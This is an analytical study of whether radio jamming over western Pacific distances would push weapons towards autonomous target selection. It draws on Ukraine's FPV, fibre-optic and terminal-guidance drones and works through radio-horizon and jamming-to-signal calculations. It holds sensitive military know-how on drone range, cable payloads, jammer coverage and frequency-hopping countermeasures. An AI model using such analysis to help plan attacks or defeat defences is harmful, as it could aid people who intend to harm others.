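# Communications denial over ocean distances as a driver of weapon autonomy

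## Jamming in Ukraine and the question it raises for the Pacific

A person usually controls a small attack drone, watching video from the aircraft, steering it and choosing what it will hit. This requires a data link, the radio, satellite or cable connection that carries commands to the weapon and sensor data back. Russia and Ukraine have spent years jamming each other's links by transmitting radio energy so that a receiver cannot make out the signal it needs. Engineers on both sides responded by building drones that rely less on the link. Planners in the United States and Australia now study that war for lessons about a conflict with China in the western Pacific, where many of the targets would be ships and the distances would be far longer. One possible conclusion is that weapons there would have to find and choose ships without contact with a person. Whether that conclusion is sound depends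 a good deal on how much the drones in Ukraine do on their own, and they do less than the word "autonomous" suggests.

### How a drone loses its link

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft, typically with four propellers, whose pilot wears goggles that show video from its forward camera. Most carry an explosive charge and fly straight into the target. Jajcay (2025) described them in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, after six months as a volunteer with a Ukrainian drone team in the Donbas. The drones he flew had no compass, satellite navigation or inertial system, so the pilot relied on the video, knowledge of the terrain and a navigator's spoken directions. Commands and video both travelled by radio, over distances of up to 10 kilometres, and a pilot who loses either signal can no longer aim.

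A drone's radio link to its pilot is weakest near the target. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that block signals within roughly 200 to 300 metres, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) study that draws on dozens of interviews. Larger jammers cover wider areas. Even a small jammer works because, in free space, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. A drone 200 metres from a jammer and 10 kilometres from its pilot is 50 times closer to the jammer, so if the jammer transmits at the same power and frequency as the pilot, its signal reaches the drone 2,500 (50²) times stronger. Better antennas and rapid changes of frequency reduce that advantage but do not eliminate it.

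Terrain can break the link between an FPV drone and its pilot even without enemy jamming, because trees, buildings and hills block the signal as the drone descends. Jajcay and his colleagues' crude remedy was to climb, point the drone at the target and hope that inertia would carry it there after they lost the signal. By his count, enemy jamming brought down the drone in 31 per cent of the team's sorties, unannounced Ukrainian jamming in about 3 per cent, and interference from other drones in at least another 3 per cent. The drone reached its intended target and exploded in 43 per cent of sorties.

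### Cable and terminal guidance

One answer to jamming was to replace the drone's radio link with a fibre-optic cable. The drone unreels the hair-thin cable behind it, and commands and video travel through the glass, where jammers cannot reach them. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army, dates the first documented Russian use to March 2024 and the first Ukrainian copies to a week later. One manufacturer she interviewed claimed to have built such a drone in 2022 but found the cable too expensive. The cable keeps the pilot in full control until impact, but it adds weight, limits range and tends to snag.

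The other answer was terminal guidance, meaning steering by onboard software in the last part of the flight. CSIS describes two Ukrainian products. With the first, VGI-9, the pilot flies towards the target area by video while the display shows how strong and clean the signal is. If jamming interrupts the flight, a cruise mode holds altitude, speed and direction until the drone has crossed the jammed zone. The pilot then searches for a target, confirms it by eye and locks on. The second is a module from The Fourth Law that costs $50 to $100. In a demonstration, the pilot flipped one switch, a red square appeared around a moving truck, and the onboard computer took control. One algorithm tracked the truck in the video while another flew the drone, and a neural network kept redrawing the truck's outline.

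While the link lasts, a VGI-9 pilot can steer the drone towards a weaker part of the vehicle. If the link drops, the attack continues, because the camera and processor that guide the drone are on board. The method works because the drone can lock onto its target from outside the small jammer's range. CSIS puts the average range of automatic recognition at about 1 kilometre in combat and 2 kilometres in the best conditions. At 60 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 1 kilometre in a minute, so a person has typically looked at the target a minute or two before the strike.

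### How much terminal guidance helps

The most quoted figures come from the same study. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation, its term for a group of functions that includes this final approach, raises the success rate from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. These estimates come from interviews, not a controlled trial, and they are not quite consistent. CSIS also calls the gain three- to fourfold, which fits a starting rate of 20 per cent, but a starting rate of 10 per cent would make it seven- or eightfold.

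Jajcay's tally allows a rough check of the CSIS range. His team's success rate would have risen from 43 to about 80 per cent if terminal guidance had prevented every loss to jamming or interference and all of those sorties had hit. The top of the CSIS range is therefore close to the most that solving the link problem could have achieved for that team. The starting rate also depends on which missions are counted, since it falls to between 20 and 30 per cent when Jajcay includes those that the team refused because it knew they would fail.

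Combat results with the software are scarce. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* reports that The Fourth Law's module, the TFL-1, hit in all 10 of its early test launches, and that a Ukrainian brigade called Nemesis then had about 50 per cent success in its first 20 combat uses. The brigade's figure is the most useful because it comes from a named unit in combat, but 10 hits in 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 30 to 70 per cent. Without the brigade's earlier rate, it is also impossible to tell how much the module helped. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, chief executive of The Fourth Law, which sells the module, claimed in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones and They’re Already Winning* that it makes strikes two to four times as effective for 10 per cent more cost.

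The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* describes a more orderly test in 2026, in which seven manufacturers faced the same scenario. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, acquire a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six of the seven hit at least twice in three attempts and won a recommendation for procurement. The result is good evidence that the tracking works on a moving vehicle, but the ministry's account mentions no jammers, decoys or return fire, so it is weak evidence of how the drones would perform in combat.

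### What is in the field in 2026, and who picks the target

In 2024 Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones of all kinds and began buying 10,000 with AI features. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates large-scale use of AI to 2025 on FPV drones and to spring 2026 on fixed-wing "middle-strike" drones, which then began hitting Russian convoys in a supply zone some 150 miles deep. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reports a tenfold rise in successful AI-guided strikes since the start of the year but does not give the starting number. It also counts more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems in use and, according to UNN's *More than 70 artificial intelligence systems help the Defense Forces strike targets*, wants such technology on every drone at the front. *UK Successfully Test-fired Three Low-Cost, Deep-Strike Weapons Intended for Ukraine* (The Aviationist, 2026)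 describes Russian and Ukrainian attack drones that fly to the target zone under human control before onboard software takes over.

Most of this is tracking. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target, and the Ukrainian ministry maintains that a human makes the decision to strike. But the ministry's list of capabilities also includes drones that detect equipment and personnel by themselves. One expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes an operator who guides a drone to the right area, after which it searches for and identifies the target alone. Another sees AI at work in "target selection and recognition" in nearly every published video of long-range strikes on Russian logistics. That remark is weak evidence about selection,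 because a video of a strike cannot show whether a person or software chose the target. Still, the step to selecting targets is technically short, because software that can recognise a truck for a pilot can also recognise one to attack. ZIR System, another of the Ukrainian companies in the CSIS study, is working towards drones that carry out an uploaded mission to find and destroy targets within a set zone.

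A clearer case of target selection comes from outside the war. In *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, Amir (2026) reports that a Swedish drone chose and bombed a target by itself, relying on a map that a person had drawn.

### Three functions and two kinds of weapon

Ukraine has no legal definition of an autonomous weapon, and CSIS found that Ukrainian sources often use "autonomous" for anything uncrewed. The word is used for at least three different functions.

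A weapon may navigate, reacquire a target or select a target on its own, and it may do any one of these without the others. Some Ukrainian long-range drones follow a planned route without satellite navigation by comparing what their cameras record with stored satellite and terrain data. The Lyutyi, which has struck many Russian oil refineries, flies parts of its route this way, but CSIS describes its final approach as mainly manual. Target reacquisition means using onboard sensors to find again a target that a person selected earlier, such as a truck that the software lost behind a row of trees. Target selection means deciding which individual target or specific group of targets to attack, and it is the only one of the three functions that takes this choice away from a person.

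US policy also classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator selected. The Harpoon anti-ship missile is a naval example when a crew fires it at a particular ship. The missile flies to where that ship should be, switches on its radar and homes in. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. The US Navy's Phalanx gun does this in its automatic mode, detecting, tracking and firing on incoming missiles without a command for each one, while a sailor stands by to stop it. An FPV drone with a VGI-9 is semi-autonomous, like the Harpoon, because the pilot chose the target, even if the drone finishes its attack in complete radio silence.

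### From Ukraine to the western Pacific

The case for expecting more than this at sea is a chain of premises:

1. In the western Pacific, the distances between operators and targets are long.
2. The links that span those distances will be cut.
3. No substitute link, whether cable, satellite or relay, will suffice.
4. Weapons must therefore select their targets themselves.

The evidence from Ukraine supports some of these steps better than others. Jajcay's losses are solid evidence that a defender can cut a cheap radio link close to what it is defending, but it is much less clear whether substitutes for that link fail. CSIS's *Lessons from the Ukraine Conflict*, which draws on interviews with four senior defence experts in March 2025, reports that mesh networks, relays, satellite links and some onboard autonomy have kept drones effective under heavy jamming. It calls this surprising and suggests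 that electronic warfare may prove less decisive than some analysts had predicted. Starlink, the commercial satellite service, let Ukrainian forces keep controlling drones despite Russian efforts to degrade their communications. China might still be able to sever such links, but Russia's failure to do so means that premise 3 needs its own evidence from the Pacific.

The argument that weapons must select their own targets also has a gap. With terminal guidance in Ukraine, the link fails and nothing replaces it, but a person has already chosen the target. Weapons would have to select targets only if nobody could pick out the ship before contact ended, or if the weapon could not find that same ship again when it arrived. Neither problem is serious with a truck one minute away, but both are more serious with a ship that keeps moving throughout a long flight. The argument depends on that difference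 at least as much as on jamming. Saying that weapons "must" select targets also assumes that a commander who cannot keep a person in contact with the weapon would rather fire than hold back.

Few people who invoke Ukraine make every step of the argument. The company that comes closest is The Fourth Law, which RBC-Ukraine reports hopes to overcome electronic warfare and aims to build fully autonomous strike drones, though its market is a land war. US officials who want the Navy to learn from the Black Sea, where Ukraine drove back a much stronger fleet with missiles and uncrewed boats, tend to make a broader argument. In a speech that Janes reported in February 2026, Navy Secretary John Phelan attributed Ukraine's success to moving, adapting and innovating faster than Russia. Rear Admiral Michael Mattis treated the fighting there as what Defense Daily called a kind of battle lab, and argued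 that uncrewed systems were no longer experimental. Both men's arguments are compatible with having a person choose every target.

Rear Admiral Doug Sasse, who heads the Navy's assessment division, is the most direct of the sceptics. According to Defense One's (2026) summary of his remarks at a naval conference in April, the United States cannot simply copy Ukraine in the "vast, well-observed Pacific". Breaking Defense (2026) reports that he also said some of Ukraine's successes relied on small, inexpensive vessels that could hide. *Ukraine’s success is a lesson, not a blueprint*, an unsigned summary of the talk in Developments Today, gives his fuller argument that Ukrainian boats had a short way to go, whereas a vessel crossing the Pacific might be observed for the entire trip.

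Sasse's objection is a good argument against copying Ukraine's boats, but it barely weakens the chain of premises. He assumes long distances, and a long crossing under observation gives an enemy more time to attack the communications link as well as the vessel. Someone could accept his objection and still conclude that Pacific weapons need more autonomy than Ukrainian ones.

Mick Ryan takes a position between the two camps. In *Translating Ukraine Lessons for the Pacific Theatre*, Ryan (2025) argues that Ukraine's experience could help Australia in almost any military contingency it faces, provided that each lesson first passes through four filters: geography and distance; terrain, vegetation and weather; politics and culture; and the capability of the likely adversary. The first filter alone rules out the ordinary FPV drone, because its radio link reached about 10 kilometres in Jajcay's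 sector and the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest.

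## How far a fibre-optic cable can guide a drone at sea

Fibre-optic cable reaches several times further than an ordinary FPV drone's radio link. If it could span the distances of the western Pacific, a person could keep choosing every target, and the premise that no substitute link will suffice would be false. Its range depends mostly on how much cable a drone can lift and how easily the cable breaks.

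### Why jammers cannot reach the signal

The drone carries the fibre on an encased, factory-wound spool attached to its underside or rear, as Braszko (2025) explains for US soldiers in *Fiber Optic Drones*. The fibre's free end stays plugged into the operator's equipment. Because the spool travels with the drone, the released fibre can lie still while the drone flies on. If the spool stayed on the ground, the drone would have to drag all the released fibre behind it.

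Jamming has no effect because a fibre link has no antenna to pick up the jammer's signal. For the same reason, an enemy cannot locate the operator by taking bearings on a transmission. Braszko notes that the drone's flight electronics still emit very weak signals, and that the connection at the operator's end can leak a little radio energy nearby. The cable itself may be a better clue to the operator's location, because it glints in the light and several cables leading back to one spot reveal a launch site.

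The picture also stays clear until impact, which Braszko counts as an advantage against inflatable decoys.

### Ranges in combat and in tests

In January 2026, fibre-guided FPV drones on both sides typically flew 15 to 25 kilometres, according to Molloy, who adds that reported ranges have since risen to about 40 to 50 kilometres. The Ukrainian company Ptashka Drones announced its first confirmed strikes with 50-kilometre spools in December 2025. Militarnyi's *Ptashka Drones Achieves 50 km Range with Successful Fiber Optic Drone Use* (2025) describes the company's footage of hits on a tank and other vehicles, but such footage cannot show how much of the spool the drone used.

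The evidence is firmer for a distance slightly below 50 kilometres. Militarnyi's *Magyar Birds Fiber-Optic Drone Hits Russian Tank 42 Kilometers From Front Line* reports that a Ukrainian brigade flew a fibre-guided drone into a hangar 42 kilometres from the front line and struck armoured vehicles there. If the pilot sat behind the Ukrainian line, the cable was longer than 42 kilometres. In April 2026, an analyst in RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* still said that 50-kilometre cables had been recorded only in some cases.

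Drones had reached these distances earlier in tests. In spring 2025 Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology cluster, was testing fibre drones with a range of up to 20 kilometres. By July many of the dozen models at its trials could reach 40 kilometres, and a fixed-wing drone called Darts had a stated range of 50 (Khrystoforov, 2025, *Ukraine tests fibre-optic drones with up to 40-km range*). The Neros Archer Fiber, an American drone, had 5 kilometres of cable at the end of 2025, and versions with 10 and 15 kilometres were planned (DroneXL, 2025).

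Spools longer than 50 kilometres exist, but there is little evidence of drones flying that far on them. Tom's Hardware relays Russian social media images from December 2025 that are said to show a 65-kilometre spool, along with a claim of a successful test. Safronov (2026) reports in *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km* that a Chinese company was offering reels of 70, 80 and 100 kilometres at exhibitions in Russia by November 2026. Price is no longer much of an obstacle. The 100-kilometre reel costs about $4,500, or $45 a kilometre, whereas one of Molloy's interviewees recalled paying $1,000 for 500 metres in 2022.

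### Weight and breakage

Published spool weights vary with the fibre and the casing. www1.ru's *Artillery is not needed* (2025) reports an unverified Russian claim of 3.8 kilograms for 50 kilometres, or 76 grams per kilometre. Lumenier's vendor specification, *Fiber Optic Canister*, lists 2.2 kilograms for 25 kilometres, or 88 grams per kilometre. A sturdier, watertight French spool suitable for underwater vehicles weighs 6.3 kilograms for 50 kilometres, or 126 grams per kilometre, according to *A French optical fiber tether spool extends drone range to 50 km* (2026).

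For comparison, the Vampire, a heavy Ukrainian multirotor bomber drone, can carry up to 15 kilograms, according to Molloy. The table below uses Lumenier's figure of 88 grams per kilometre and assumes that weight grows in proportion to length.

| Cable length | Spool weight | Payload left for a warhead | Optical loss, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km | 1.8 kg | 13.2 kg | 7 dB |
| 50 km | 4.4 kg | 10.6 kg | 17.5 dB |
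| 100 km | 8.8 kg | 6.2 kg | 35 dB |
| 200 km | 17.6 kg | None (2.6 kg too heavy) | 70 dB |

At 200 kilometres the spool alone weighs more than the Vampire can lift, and even the lightest of the three published figures would put it at 15.2 kilograms. The table also makes the shorter cables look more practical than they are, because it ignores the battery. Molloy puts the Vampire's range with a payload at no more than 40 kilometres, so its battery would probably run out before it had unwound a 50-kilometre cable. Smaller drones reach their limit sooner. A Brave1 representative quoted by Khrystoforov said that some drones could not yet fly with large reels, and that heavier reels cut the payload significantly.

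The last column shows signal loss, calculated from a manufacturer's upper limit of 0.35 decibels per kilometre, which *Surviving in Ocean Worlds* (2022) cites for a cable meant to trail behind a probe in the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa. Every 10 decibels of loss cuts the light to a tenth. At 25 kilometres, the top of the typical combat range in January 2026, at least an eighth of the light still arrives. At 50 kilometres nearly 2 per cent does, which is still enough for ordinary long-distance telecommunications receivers. Most combat drones were therefore stopping well short of the distance at which the light would have become too weak to use. Optical loss becomes a serious obstacle at around 100 kilometres, and at 200 it could leave as little as one ten-millionth of the light, but a multirotor drone would not get that far.

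Breakage is harder to quantify. None of the accounts cited here gives the share of flights that end with a broken cable, which is the figure a naval planner would most want. Braszko says a drone can cut the cable with its own propeller or snap it by circling an object. Khrystoforov adds that roads and sharp edges tear it, and that badly wound fibre comes off in spring-like loops that weaken the signal and can lose the drone. Manufacturing faults make this worse. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), a Ukrainian soldier described a risky trip to swap defective fibre drones for working ones. DroneXL (2026) found snagged spools and lost video feeds in two years of accounts from operators on both sides, and describes one front-line unit's remedy, a second control channel by radio.

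The sources also disagree about how much obstacles matter. Braszko claims that fast drones can release cable without tangling it even in forests. But one of Molloy's interviewees saw drones in Russia's Kursk region that had to slow down among the trees, where Ukrainian soldiers shot them down with shotguns. Speed and the density of the vegetation may explain the difference, and neither is a problem over open water.

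### What changes over water

Wind, waves and currents can disturb a fibre-optic cable at sea, though there are no trees or buildings to snag it. The most direct evidence comes from Vitaliy Kim, governor of Ukraine's Mykolaiv region, who says in Korabelov.info's *Water Is No Longer an Obstacle* that Russian fibre drones can fly up to 27 kilometres, enough to cross the Dnipro-Buh estuary, but remain unstable over water. He mentions one recorded case, in calm weather, and the open Pacific is much rougher than an estuary.

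Wind pushes on the cable still in the air, and Braszko warns that a long line makes a drone "sail" and makes it harder to control. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s Ptashka smashes strike quadcopter records* reports that the Ptashka can fly in strong gusts, while UNITED24 Media lists extreme weather among the weaknesses of fibre drones. Neither was describing flight over the sea. Cable that falls on land stays where it fell, but at sea waves would lift and drop it and currents would carry it sideways, so the drone would need spare cable to absorb the pull. The fibre would eventually sink, although water supports most of its weight. The French spool weighs only 1.7 kilograms in seawater.

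If a boat keeps moving after it launches a drone, it pulls on cable that the water is holding back, and it may draw the cable into its own propeller. The boat could stop, which would make it easier to hit, or it could let out cable from a second spool on the boat.

Russian developers have avoided the problem by fixing one end of the cable in place while the boat moves. Mezha's *Russia has developed an unmanned combat boat using fiber optics* describes a small attack boat, from a company called Ushkuynik, with an armoured cable that sinks to the seabed. The boat can ram a target or launch radio-controlled FPV drones. UNITED24 Media reports that analysts at Defense Express regard the fibre as a workaround for Russia's weak satellite communications, useful for attacks on Odesa, Mykolaiv or Kherson from the nearby occupied coast.

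Weight matters much less for a boat than for an aircraft. The Europa cable weighs 0.6 kilograms per kilometre with its protective jacket, so 100 kilometres of it would weigh 60 kilograms. A large drone boat could carry that easily, so optical loss or damage to the cable would limit the boat's range instead.

Speed also limits drones that chase ships. A soldier interviewed by Molloy put a fibre drone's speed at about 60 kilometres an hour, and the French manufacturer rates its spool for up to 90. At the lower speed, a drone needs 50 minutes to fly 50 kilometres. A warship sailing away at 30 knots, or 56 kilometres an hour, would be almost as fast, and the drone could use up its cable while gaining little on the ship.

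### Launching from a boat near the target

These problems shrink if the drone starts close to its target. Ukraine's Sea Baby, an uncrewed boat, has a range of about 1,500 kilometres and a payload of 2,000 kilograms. Military Times (2026) cites Russian accounts that it carries six to eight FPV drones in side compartments, some guided by fibre-optic cable. Sea drones carrying fibre-guided FPVs struck the Russian ports of Tuapse and Novorossiysk in September 2025. Ukraine had already launched drones from boats against gas platforms near Crimea in 2024, according to UNITED24 Media. All of these targets stood still or lay close to shore, so the attacks are weaker evidence that the method would work against ships under way.

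The American military is interested in such boats. Military Times reports that US special forces sank a target ship with another Ukrainian boat, the Magura, during an exercise off the Philippines in June 2026. The article does not mention fibre-guided drones in that test.

In this arrangement, the cable connects the drone to the boat, but the operator may be hundreds of kilometres away and still needs a radio or satellite link to the boat. If an enemy cuts that link, only the boat's computer can still communicate with the drone through the intact cable. Military Times describes the Sea Baby as mainly remote-piloted, with AI-assisted navigation and targeting for when communications fail.

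The cable still helps, because the boat can stay 20 or 30 kilometres from the target, where any jamming from the target is much weaker, and send the drone on alone. A crewed vessel could solve the problem completely by putting the operator at the other end of the cable, but this would bring people within 50 kilometres of an enemy warship.

### Defending Taiwan's coast

A Reuters columnist judged control cables "much less useful at sea" than on land in *Ukraine's Drone Success Shapes US Pacific 'Hellscape' Strategy* (Marine Technology News, 2024). He was referring to captured Russian drones that trailed little more than a kilometre of cable. His judgement still holds for long ocean flights but is out of date near a coast, where ranges of 20 to 50 kilometres are now useful.

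A defender on Taiwan could fix one end of the cable on land and launch drones as the invasion fleet approached. Landing craft must approach the beach whether or not their jammers work, and for the last 20 kilometres they would be within the ordinary range of fibre drones. The longest cables could reach ships waiting further out. The operator could see each vessel and choose among them until impact. The same column mentions analysts' suggestion that drones from Kinmen, a group of Taiwanese islands just off the Chinese coast, could attack nearby ports and military sites. Fibre could cover those distances, though operators on the islands would be very exposed.

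Supply may be a bigger problem for Taiwan than range. Brave1 acknowledged to Khrystoforov that Ukrainian manufacturers depend on Chinese fibre. Safronov cites a report that China sent Russia more than 500,000 kilometres of fibre in August 2025, enough for 25,000 spools of 20 kilometres. Taiwan would need large stocks or another supplier before a war with China, which makes most of the fibre Ukraine uses.

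### Wire-guided torpedoes

Submarines have used the same principle for decades. A heavyweight torpedo such as the American Mark 48, which entered service in the early 1970s, trails a thin wire back to the submarine that fired it. The torpedo and submarine both unspool wire as they move apart, so the wire stays almost still in the water. The crew can steer the torpedo using the submarine's larger sonar and redirect it if the target turns out to be the wrong ship. Some newer torpedoes, including the German DM2A4, use optical fibre and can travel about 50 kilometres.

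Torpedoes avoid most of the problems of a cable-guided drone. They are heavy enough that a few kilograms of fibre make little difference, and they are not exposed to wind. The operator is also on board the submarine, so there is no second link that could fail. If the wire breaks, the torpedo can continue with its own sonar. Whether it then finds the ship the crew chose or selects a new one depends on when the wire broke and what else is nearby.

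### Which Pacific distances a cable covers

In reasonable weather, a fibre-optic cable can credibly guide a drone at sea over about 25 kilometres, and possibly over 50. That range covers Taiwan's landing beaches, the waters around Kinmen, and the final approach from a submarine or drone boat already near its target, but not the full width of the Taiwan Strait. The strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest point, so a 50-kilometre cable from Taiwan would reach less than halfway across. A 100-kilometre reel would fall about 30 kilometres short, even if a drone could carry it to the end.

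A fibre-optic cable cannot guide a drone over ocean distances. Guam is about 2,700 kilometres from Taiwan, and a cable that long would weigh nearly 240 kilograms at Lumenier's figure for weight per kilometre and deliver no usable light. Any link to a weapon over such distances has to use radio, either directly or through a relay or satellite.

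## Whether jamming could cover the open ocean

A long-range weapon cannot trail optical fibre across an ocean, so its operator has to reach it by radio, which an enemy can try to jam. The Russian army can put a jammer behind every stretch of the front on land, but at sea a jammer has to be on a ship, an aircraft, a satellite or an island. This makes it very hard to jam a whole ocean, though a fleet can still jam the few tens of kilometres around its own ships.

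### Jammer density in Ukraine

During the Donbas offensive in the spring and summer of 2022, Russian forces set up as many as 10 electronic warfare complexes for every 20 kilometres of front. By spring 2023 they had about one major system for every 10 kilometres, usually some 7 kilometres behind the line, and nearly every platoon had its own small jammer. Both estimates rest largely on Ukrainian military sources. The lower figure for 2023 does not necessarily mean that jamming declined, because a "complex" and a "major system" may not be the same thing.

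Both figures are also old by the standards of this war. Dragoman's *The “Waiters” Are Everywhere, Trench Electronic Warfare and Mortars Are Dying Out* cites a Ukrainian electronic warfare captain who thought front-line jammers were quickly becoming less useful.

Even the density of Russian jammers in Ukraine in 2022 did not produce a continuous communications blackout. The jammers could suppress ordinary Ukrainian radios up to about 10 kilometres beyond the front line, but they also disrupted Russian equipment. *Competitive Electronic Warfare in Modern Land Operations* (Watling and Sylvia, 2025) describes commanders on both sides who want to stop enemy drones but also want video from their own. Both armies therefore reduce jamming at certain times, and they fly drones on frequencies so close together that neither can jam the other's drones without disrupting its own. A fleet that depends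 on radio links would face the same problem when jamming an enemy.

Jamming an area is also expensive. One Russian system that jams the uplink to Starlink satellites costs $1.5 million and needs 12 antennas on six trailers to cover 20 square kilometres, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine hunts down Russian jammers targeting Starlink satellites*.

### The radio horizon

The frequencies that carry live video travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth blocks them. The maximum distance between two antennas that can still "see" each other is roughly:

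**d ≈ 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)**

Here d is the distance in kilometres, and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas above the sea in metres. The distance is 4.12 times the sum of the square roots of the two heights. Without an atmosphere the multiplier would be 3.57, but air bends radio waves slightly downwards, so they reach a little further.

The table applies the formula to three places where a navy could put a jammer.

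| Jammer | Reach to a weapon at 5 m | Reach to a weapon at 1,000 m | Area covered at 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship, 30 m mast | 32 km | 153 km | 3,200 km² |
| Coastal hill, 400 m | 92 km | 213 km | 26,000 km², partly land |
| Aircraft, 10,000 m | 421 km | 542 km | 557,000 km² |

These limits come only from geometry, and a jammer may be too weak to have any effect at such distances. The formula also has exceptions. Humid layers of air over the sea sometimes trap radio waves and carry them beyond the horizon, and shortwave signals can bounce off the upper atmosphere, though they carry too little data for good live video.

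Ships alone could not cover the open ocean. The Philippine Sea, between Taiwan and Guam, has an area of about 5 million square kilometres. Jamming low-flying weapons everywhere in it would take nearly 1,600 ships, even if their circles of coverage fitted together without gaps or overlaps. The whole Chinese navy has a little over 370 ships and submarines, according to the US Department of Defense.

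The horizon is a much smaller obstacle for aircraft. About 11 aircraft, suitably spaced and always in the air, would have a line of sight to every low-flying weapon in the Philippine Sea. But they would struggle to transmit with enough power, and they would have to circle far from home while transmitting continuously, revealing their positions to an enemy.

A satellite has an even longer line of sight, but a jammer in low orbit, 500 kilometres up, is at least that far from the weapon and passes out of view within minutes.

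The horizon limits the operator as much as the jammer. A ship with a 30-metre mast loses contact with a weapon flying at 5 metres after 32 kilometres, even without jamming. Keeping contact at 100 kilometres would require an antenna about 490 metres up, which in practice means an aircraft or a relay drone.

### The jamming-to-signal ratio

If the jammer and the operator can both reach the weapon, the outcome depends on the same square law that lets a small jammer in Ukraine overpower a distant pilot. As a formula:

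**J/S = (P_J / P_S) × (d_S / d_J)²**

The jamming-to-signal ratio at the weapon is J/S = (P_J/P_S) × (d_S/d_J)², where J is the strength of the jamming and S is the strength of the operator's signal. P_J and P_S are the powers that the jammer and the operator radiate towards the weapon, including any gain from focusing the beam, and d_J and d_S are their distances from it.

If an operator 100 kilometres from a weapon and a jammer 10 kilometres from it transmit at equal power, the jamming reaches the weapon 100 times stronger than the operator's signal. If the jammer is instead an aircraft 400 kilometres away, it needs 16 times the operator's power to match that signal, even if the operator takes no countermeasures. A handful of aircraft could therefore have line of sight to the whole Philippine Sea and still fail to jam it.

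The same arithmetic helps a ship defending itself. Suppose an operator in an aircraft stays 200 kilometres from an enemy warship and sends a weapon towards it at a height of 5 metres. For most of the flight, the ship's jammer is below the weapon's horizon and has no effect. The jamming first reaches the weapon 32 kilometres from the ship, where at equal transmitter power it is 28 times stronger than the operator's signal. At 10 kilometres it is 361 times stronger.

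A fleet can therefore concentrate its jamming on the approaches to its ships instead of covering the whole ocean. As in Ukraine, a weapon's communications link is weakest on the final approach, where the attack succeeds or fails.

The amount of autonomy a weapon needs depends on how long it spends inside the jammed zone. A missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour crosses 32 kilometres in a little over two minutes. If jamming from the target ship were the only threat to the link, a person could look at the ship and confirm it as the target about two minutes before impact, not much earlier than a Ukrainian pilot with terminal guidance does. The missile would need to track that ship or find it again, but it would not need to select a target. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour would be out of contact for almost 11 minutes, which would make finding the ship again considerably harder.

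Escorts can lengthen the time between the start of jamming and impact. A jamming ship stationed 50 kilometres ahead of an aircraft carrier would start jamming the missile when it was 82 kilometres from the carrier, about five and a half minutes before impact. A jamming aircraft above the fleet could start even earlier.

A jammer's signal also has to reach the receiver it is meant to disrupt, and a two-way data link has a receiver at each end. The weapon receives commands close to the enemy ship, while the operator receives video much further away. If the weapon is 10 kilometres from the ship, the operator is 100 kilometres behind the weapon, and all transmitters have equal power, the ship's jamming is 100 times as strong as the commands at the weapon but only about 0.8 times as strong as the video at the operator. The operator might still see the attack after losing the ability to call it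 off. In practice, a small weapon transmits weakly, so a warship with enough power could jam both directions.

### Antennas, frequency hopping and power

The simple ratio applies only if the weapon receives signals equally well from every direction and the jammer knows which frequency to use. Better radios are designed so that neither condition holds. According to the Kyiv School of Economics, Ukrainian firms have turned to multi-band modems, directional links and phased-array antennas, which steer a beam electronically.

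A weapon's directional antenna works best against jamming when the operator and the jammer are in different directions. This is often true in an attack on a ship, because the operator is behind the weapon and the ship is in front. Suppose the antenna picks up the operator's signal 100 times better than the ship's, the operator is 100 kilometres away, and both transmit at equal power. The ship's jamming would then match the operator's signal at a distance of 10 kilometres, rather than 100 without the antenna's advantage. That advantage disappears if a jamming aircraft gets onto the same bearing as the operator. The antenna may also be too large for a small drone, since a dish with that much gain would be more than a metre wide at 1 gigahertz, though higher frequencies allow smaller dishes.

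In frequency hopping, the transmitter and receiver jump between frequencies in a secret sequence, so a jammer must either follow the jumps or spread its power over the whole band. Link 16, the tactical radio network of the United States and its allies, hops among 51 frequencies. A jammer that covers all of them puts only about 2 per cent of its power on each. Adding frequency hopping to the directional antenna would cut the jamming distance from 10 kilometres to 1.4.

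A jammer can in principle follow the frequency hops. Watling and Sylvia describe a group of four software-defined radios, in which three listen to the target's transmissions while the fourth jams them and adapts as they change. But at sea, the time signals take to travel limits this method. If the weapon is between the operator and a ship 10 kilometres further on, the operator's signal has to travel past the weapon to the ship, and the jamming has to travel back. The extra 20 kilometres takes 67 microseconds. Link 16 hops about every 13 microseconds, so the jamming would arrive five hops late even if the ship reacted instantly. The ship could keep up only if the weapon were within about 2 kilometres of it.

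Cheap drones get some of the same benefit by using unusual frequencies. Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones* (2025) reports that in one sector 20 per cent of Russian drones used frequencies between 400 and 490 megahertz and another 30 per cent between 720 and 1,020 megahertz. A jammer tuned to one of these bands would have missed drones using the other. Changing frequency protects drones only temporarily, and CSIS found that it gave Russian drone units brief windows in which to operate.

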